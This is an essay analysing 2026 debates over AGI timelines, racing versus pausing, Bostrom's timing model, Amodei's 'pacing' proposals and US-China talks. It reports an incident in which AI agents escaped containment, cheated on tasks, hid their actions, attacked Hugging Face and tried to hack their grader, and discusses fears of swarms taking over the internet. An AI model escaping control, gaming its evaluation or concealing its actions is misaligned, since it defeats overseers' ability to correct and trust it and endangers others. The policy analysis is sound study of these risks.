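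A government that expects to lose its lead might decide to sprint while it is still ahead. Suppose that in 2026 American officials expect China to catch up in 2035. If AGI is due in 2030, the United States will get there first without speeding up. If it is due in 2038, American developers would have to do 12 years of work in nine, by working a third faster. If it is due in 2050, they would have to work 2.7 times as fast. The argument for sprinting is therefore strongest when AGI is due soon after the lead runs out. Even then, it depends on China not speeding up in response.

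The same expectation is a reason to bargain early, since the United States can offer and threaten more while it is ahead. But if China expects to catch up by 2035, it has little reason to sign an agreement in 2026 that keeps it behind. It might still sign if it feared that the United States would win before then, or that either country would lose control. Marsh is unsure whether a larger American lead would help, because it could push a reluctant China to negotiate but could also persuade the United States that it doesn't need a deal.

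A later date might also make governments less willing to act. Marsh wrote that political will was already extremely low, mostly because officials did not really believe that AGI could arrive within a few years. Ord worries that people who warn about AI will look discredited if years pass without dramatic effects, particularly since so many newspapers reported 2027 as a firm prediction. Elections also weaken the incentive to act, because a president may expect to leave the problem to a successor. Ord calculates that one of Kokotajlo's 2026 forecasts implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current presidential term, so a president who accepted that forecast would see a 72% chance of leaving office first.

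Alarm won't necessarily fade, though. Ord thinks AI could push unemployment above 10% by 2035, and the public might then demand much stricter regulation. A slow and visible transition could produce more political will than a sudden one. The most harmful path would be a long quiet period followed by a fast takeoff, because governments would neglect preparation and then run out of time for it.

### Acting without knowing the date

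Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, but he thinks quoting it is misleading. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Ord warns officials against two mistakes. One is to use the uncertainty to justify believing whichever date suits them. For instance, an official who wanted to win a technology race could cite slow progress to dismiss the dangers and still demand more speed. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date is clear, because by then only crude responses will be possible.

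He recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Betting would mean acting as if early arrival were certain. For example, take the 28% chance of arrival by the end of this presidential term, and suppose that preparing for early arrival does three times as much good if arrival is early as preparing for later arrival does if it is later. Early arrival then accounts for 54% of the expected benefit from equal effort on each, which justifies giving it a large share of the effort, but not all of it.

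One commenter in an online discussion of *Broad Timelines* thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The commenter argued that plans for the near future can be more specific because less will have changed, and that an early AGI would probably be more dangerous. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines has special advantages but still wanted a balanced portfolio.

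Governments can test a policy by asking how it would perform in several futures. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for this purpose, ranging from a plateau in AI's abilities to a rapid takeoff. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman did something similar for American strategy in *Foreign Affairs*. The table applies this test to policies proposed by different sides.

| Policy | If AGI comes early | If AGI comes late |
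|---|---|---|
| Audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Outsiders are likelier to learn of a secret intelligence explosion | Regulators learn which harms are real |
| Technical experts in government | Officials can respond quickly | Officials regulate everyday AI better |
| A chip register and trial inspections | A quick agreement becomes possible | They help less as dangerous AI needs fewer chips |
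| Tight chip export controls | They probably preserve a lead | They may strengthen China's chip industry |
| A crash programme to build AGI | It may secure a lead, but also risks war and loss of control | It starts a long race early |
| Open release of the most advanced models | Dangerous systems may spread beyond recall | More people benefit, and defenders have better tools |
| New research fields and long training programmes | Most of the results come too late | The benefits can grow for decades |

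The first two policies are cheap and useful whichever date is right. A chip register is a reasonable hedge because it commits nobody to a race or a pause, and governments can drop it if it stops working. A crash programme is much harder to reverse, because a rival that has responded to it may not stop when the United States does.

A ten-year research programme is still worth starting, because it has a good chance of finishing in time on Ord's forecast and a government can run it alongside emergency planning. But a government can't both release its most advanced models to everyone and keep them from its rivals, so on questions like that it has to decide which mistake would be worse.

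### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the people who would die during a pause, about 170,000 a day from all causes, whereas most arguments for a pause treat waiting as safe. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, who may reasonably wait for a better surgeon, but not forever.

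His model counts only the interests of people alive now. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%.

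People can also launch later, when safety research has reduced the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, Bostrom finds that the best time to launch is after about eight months. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, and another year of research would reduce it by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die of other causes in that year, and most of them would have lived if the launch had happened and gone well. The gain and the loss are roughly equal, so there is no reason to wait longer. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years.

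A more detailed version explains why Bostrom favours moving fast and then pausing. He assumes that safety research progresses fastest just after developers build AGI, because researchers can then study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk is 20%, and research reduces it by 5% a year until AGI exists. The rate then rises to 70% a year for about four months, falls to 25% a year for the following year, and then drops back.

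In this scenario, the best pause before deployment is about nine months if nobody can change when AGI arrives. If developers can make it arrive sooner, the best plan is to build it as soon as possible and then pause for about 16 months. For extreme pessimists, who put the starting risk at 95%, the best plan is not to hurry at all and to pause for five years after reaching AGI.

The best pause is shorter when AGI is further away, because researchers do more of the work beforehand. At a starting risk of 20%, it falls from nine months to less than four if AGI is 20 years away instead of five. This assumes researchers can learn useful things about AGI before it exists.

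Bostrom's argument gives little support to a race between countries. In his model, a single decision-maker chooses when to build AGI and how long to pause, and no rival might deploy first. A competitor who rushed to AGI and then could not risk pausing would lose the months in which safety research is most productive. To pause, a government that accepted his reasoning would need either a lead of more than a year or an agreement with its rivals.

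The main objection is that the model ignores the future generations who would never live if AI killed everyone. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves it for another paper. His 2003 work showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

The omission greatly changes the result. The simpler model has a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. If humanity's long-term survival is worth 100 times as much as the full benefit of superintelligence to everyone alive now, and nothing else threatens extinction, the best delay in that model rises from eight months to about 56 years. About three-quarters of the people alive today would die before the launch.

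## 2026: AGI looks closer and leading developers call for slowing down

AI began to advance faster in 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Several company leaders called for a slowdown in response, including one who had long argued for staying ahead of China. Their calls do not fit the argument that short timelines favour racing, under which the people who thought AGI was closest should have pushed hardest for speed. Given the same progress, the White House decided to press ahead.

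### How the forecasts fared

Some of Aschenbrenner's 2024 predictions can now be checked. By June 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. The table compares the predictions with what had happened by early December 2026.

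| Prediction in *Situational Awareness* | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms many college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | Right |
| AI investment reaches $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP | 2027 | Roughly on course |
| AI engineers make research 1.5 to 2 times faster | 2026 or 2027 | Research has sped up, but it is unclear by how much |
| AI's frightening abilities change the mood in Washington | 2026 or 2027 | Partly right |
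| AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher | End of 2027 | Not yet, and still possible |
| The government runs a project to build superintelligence | 2027 or 2028 | No sign of it yet |

Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and investment have been more accurate than his predictions about politics. The government did become more involved. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The same article mentions reports that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working with the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. But this is much less than the national project he predicted, and in September the White House asked the companies to police themselves.

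His record makes AGI by the end of 2027 more believable than it seemed to many readers in 2024. It provides little evidence for his other premises, because nobody has yet had a decisive lead or broken an AI treaty.

Amodei's forecasting record is also mixed. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that early in 2025 Amodei expected AI to write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This proved largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was 20% to 40%.

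Amodei's forecast for powerful AI had also slipped by roughly a year before he began to call for a slowdown. In January 2025 he thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In June 2026 he wrote that another year or two of the same trends would probably produce it, which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

### Amodei's position before the summer

In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could also be considerably further off. In notes on the essay, Lockwood quotes Amodei's estimate that AI might also be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help.

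Amodei nevertheless called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it much, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement that might persuade them to stop.

Amodei did allow for a slight slowdown. He thought limits on chips and chipmaking machines would delay the autocracies by a few years, and democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully while still finishing comfortably first. This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety, but Amodei relied more on chip controls and less on secrecy to create the lead.

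By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from his own company, had shown that the most advanced AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He proposed a system like aircraft certification, in which independent testers would check the largest models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate research that would make these dangers worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

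His policy on China stayed much the same. A coalition of democracies would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and make membership attractive to other countries. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Those armies were at least 400 years apart, so taken literally, the comparison implies military technology advancing more than 130 times faster than usual, far beyond the tenfold speed-up he had guessed for biology. The comparison is only a figure of speech, but a three-year lead would give that large an advantage only if takeoff were extremely fast.

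### What changed in September

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow the rate at which AI gains new abilities, but not to stop development.

One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic had published a report on this trend in June. Amodei now thought that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI.

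His other reason was an incident at OpenAI that summer. Martin describes how a swarm of the company's AI agents broke out of a contained environment, cheated on their tasks and hid what they were doing. They attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Amodei, they also tried to hack the system that graded them, and similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

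The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could cause a catastrophe. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models misbehave in revealing ways, so he thought an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

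If he is right, a delay becomes more useful as AGI gets closer, so short timelines favour slowing down. A late delay is also more useful in Bostrom's model, because safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the real system. In 2023, people who wanted a surgical pause also hoped to save the delay until AGI was close.

A pause in 2023 could still have been a good way to prepare for a later agreement, even if it was a poor way to study dangerous models. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers would need two to five years to develop and introduce secure processors that check what AI chips are doing. If that work had started in earnest in March 2023, it would have finished between March 2025 and March 2028 by that estimate. Amodei's argument in January 2026 that nobody could enforce a slowdown might then have been weaker.

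### Other explanations for the shift

The nearness of AGI is only one possible reason for the change, and several others appeared at almost the same time. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced his announcement nine days later, when it had 172 million views. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned. According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with the essay within 24 hours.

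Martin attributes the wider change in public opinion to the Hugging Face attack, growing evidence that people were trying to misuse AI, and mounting warnings from scientists. Anthropic had just reported that some users had tried to get Claude's help with research that could contribute to biological weapons. Many more people had also used AI and seen for themselves how powerful it was.

The incidents probably explain more of Amodei's change of position than his forecast does. In January he wrote that governments might eventually need much stronger measures, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September he thought he had some of that evidence. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because a model's attempts to cheat are frightening only if it is close to being able to do serious harm.

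Public alarm may explain the essay's timing better than it explains its content. Amodei described a view he had formed over several months, and the Hugging Face attack came before Coxon's resignation.

Commercial interest may also explain the call to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that affected every company equally would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

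This explanation has some difficulties. Shares in AI companies fell after the essay, and Martin thinks the companies' enormous valuations gave them a strong incentive not to slow down. OpenAI and xAI also supported the idea, although a policy that froze the ranking would have left them behind Anthropic. They might have hoped that Anthropic would slow down more than they would, or they might have been as worried as they claimed.

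The leading developers' actions are better evidence than their statements. Sam Altman delayed OpenAI's sale of shares until the company could make safety decisions with confidence. But on 29 September OpenAI presented a range of products intended to make AI more persistent and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

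Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where nobody wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will too. If so, as in the short race that Han and colleagues modelled, leaders could sincerely ask for a slowdown while their companies carried on at nearly full speed.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

The September essay proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices and examine models during training. Some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff.
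2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not its competitors followed. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, calls this the first time a laboratory has promised such measures unilaterally, but considers them modest. Evaluators can tell outsiders how fast and how carefully a company is working, but do not slow it down.

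At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed a more direct limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides testing, risk assessments and embedded evaluators, he wanted American legislation to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. After a company built a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help develop later ones. A regulator could make the wait much longer. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait and delay one pretraining run by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model.

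He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits. He also thought that developers could build it safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A week later, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if his main objection is to a pause that China could ignore. That would put him in a trust dilemma. His November essay suggests that he also dislikes giving up the benefits of AI, which a pause would require even if China complied.

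### How much time pacing would gain

On 1 December, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Amodei. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the group's model to estimate how much time a waiting period would gain. The estimates for the longer waiting period assume that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model, which Lifland considers generous. Those for the shorter one assume that it would apply throughout takeoff. They are the medians of wide ranges:

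| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime and the company would start the run with better methods. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

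A waiting period can delay AI by more than its own length because it applies to one model after another. In a simple example with invented numbers, each new model takes 12 months of work at the original speed and doubles the speed of research as soon as developers are allowed to use it. With a two-month waiting period, developers have to keep working with the older model for two months after each new one is finished.

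| | No waiting period | Two-month waiting period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new model | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| Second | Month 18 | Month 19 | 1 month |
| Third | Month 21 | Month 23 | 2 months |
| Fourth | Month 22.5 | Month 25.5 | 3 months |
| Fifth | Month 23.25 | Month 27 | 3.75 months |

The waiting period does not affect the first new model, and it helps most when new models would otherwise follow within weeks of each other. It therefore slows takeoff more than it postpones AGI. The arguments in *Situational Awareness* imply that slowing takeoff is more valuable than postponing AGI.

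In the same example, a developer that waited alone would lose much or all of its lead. A rival that started three months behind and ignored the rule would catch up by the fourth model and be slightly ahead by the fifth. A rival that started six months behind would still be more than two months behind at the fifth. Lifland's estimates imply that if the United States adopted a 60-to-90-day waiting period and China did not, a six-month US lead would shrink to between one and two and a half months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. This assumes that China's own progress did not depend on American models.

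Amodei's proposal is therefore small enough for a country with a moderate lead to adopt alone, but it gains little time. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Two months is a twelfth to a sixth of that, so to gain a year or two, a regulator would have to extend the waiting period considerably or add other limits.

Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei puts more hope in blocking models that reach certain abilities before safety measures have caught up. Blocking them would focus the delay on dangerous models, but somebody would have to decide whether each model was safe enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes over those decisions. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than safety, but a cap would also slow harmless research.

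### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland agrees that AGI is close and concludes that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, either the AI Futures Project's plan or a halt like the one in MIRI's draft agreement.

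The United States would resume developing AI only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down as well.

Much of the disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment will take. Amodei hopes the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as suggesting that a slowdown within the United States might be enough. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so only an agreement could provide enough time.

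The plan's main weakness is that it needs a way to tell when talks have failed. If the United States paused with a one-year lead while China carried on, six months of unsuccessful talks would use up half of that lead. China could gain by keeping the talks going without intending to sign. The United States could reduce this danger by setting a deadline, or by continuing the pause only if China admitted inspectors or stopped its own largest training runs. Aguirre's proposal for a conditional pause works in much the same way.

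Amodei and Lifland would both accept a verified freeze that included China. Amodei wants China to commit before the United States stops, while Lifland wants the United States to stop first to get that commitment. They disagree partly about whether an American pause would make China more likely to hold back or just give it a chance to catch up, and neither can show how China would respond.

### The case for pressing ahead

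The American government rejected both approaches, at least at first. On 29 September President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry for policing itself.

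The same day, Trump promised not to stifle the technology. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president stressed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only a start. The accord supports something like the embedded evaluators that are his first step, but Basu summarizes its message to companies as "press ahead".

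Supporters of racing can point to evidence about China. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) warned that China's leaders knew where they were behind and were mobilizing vast national resources to catch up with and overtake the United States. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of advanced AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering that lead.

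The events of 2026 also strengthened one of the arguments for racing. If AI has started to speed up its own development, a month of lead is worth more than it was in 2024. The evidence that persuaded Amodei to ask for a slowdown also supports Aschenbrenner's premise about takeoff. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese victory can accept everything Amodei reports about recursive self-improvement and still conclude that the United States should hurry.

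This argument is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against a waiting period that uses up only part of the lead, and it hardly applies to a freeze that both countries can verify. The White House's position is easiest to defend if the danger of losing control is small.

### Whether Amodei's approach helps or hinders a deal

Some critics think Amodei's own policy makes an agreement with China harder. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it, and notes that he called his position on China hawkish in a television interview. The criticism has some force, because Amodei wants to coordinate with the Chinese government while keeping it permanently behind. Chinese officials can read in his June essay that he wants China behind, and that a country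 three years behind might be as helpless as a medieval army.

Amodei can reply that he insists on verification because he distrusts China's government, and that countries can make deals with rivals they dislike. The United States and the Soviet Union signed most of their arms treaties while preparing to fight each other. But those treaties usually benefited both sides. An agreement that slowed both countries equally would preserve the American lead, so China would have to value safety enough to accept staying behind.

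Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently second. They argue that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. China would then be choosing between slowing down with the United States and slowing down alone, which makes the mutual deal more attractive.

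A threat of this kind works only if China can avoid the punishment by agreeing. In his November essay, Amodei wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If the United States keeps its chip controls whatever China does, it can't offer to relax them in return for Chinese restraint, so it would need to threaten something worse or offer something else. But if it relaxes the controls as part of a deal, a later breakout by China would be more dangerous because China would have more chips.

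The closer AGI seems, the harder it is to get this trade right. Tighter chip controls might take years to have their full effect, so they are a weak threat if AGI is 18 months away. Cutting off access to chips or services that Chinese companies already use would hurt them sooner, but it might convince China that it has to race.

### The American and Chinese talks

The possibility of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to use their new dialogue on AI to define the most urgent safety concerns, share research and discuss pacing.

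After the September meeting, the White House announced only steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped swarm of agents for a deliberate attack by the other, but it would not limit what either may build.

Aschenbrenner had predicted that governments alarmed enough to want a safety treaty would also be too interested in winning to sign one. The September meeting is slight evidence against a strong version of his view, in which alarm would only intensify the race. Public fear of AI led the two governments to talk more, and they began to build a channel they would need in a crisis. But, as he had expected, they did not agree to any limits on training, computing power or the use of AI in AI research.

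Aschenbrenner's prediction hasn't been fully tested, because probably neither government was as alarmed as he had in mind. Trump's administration was telling companies to press ahead in the same weeks that it was arranging the hotline. It could have refused limits because it wanted to win despite the danger, as Aschenbrenner expected, or because it did not think the danger was very great. Stronger evidence of danger might change its policy if it had doubted the danger, but probably not if it wanted to win anyway.

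The talks had also barely begun, whereas the test ban of 1963 took almost five years to negotiate.
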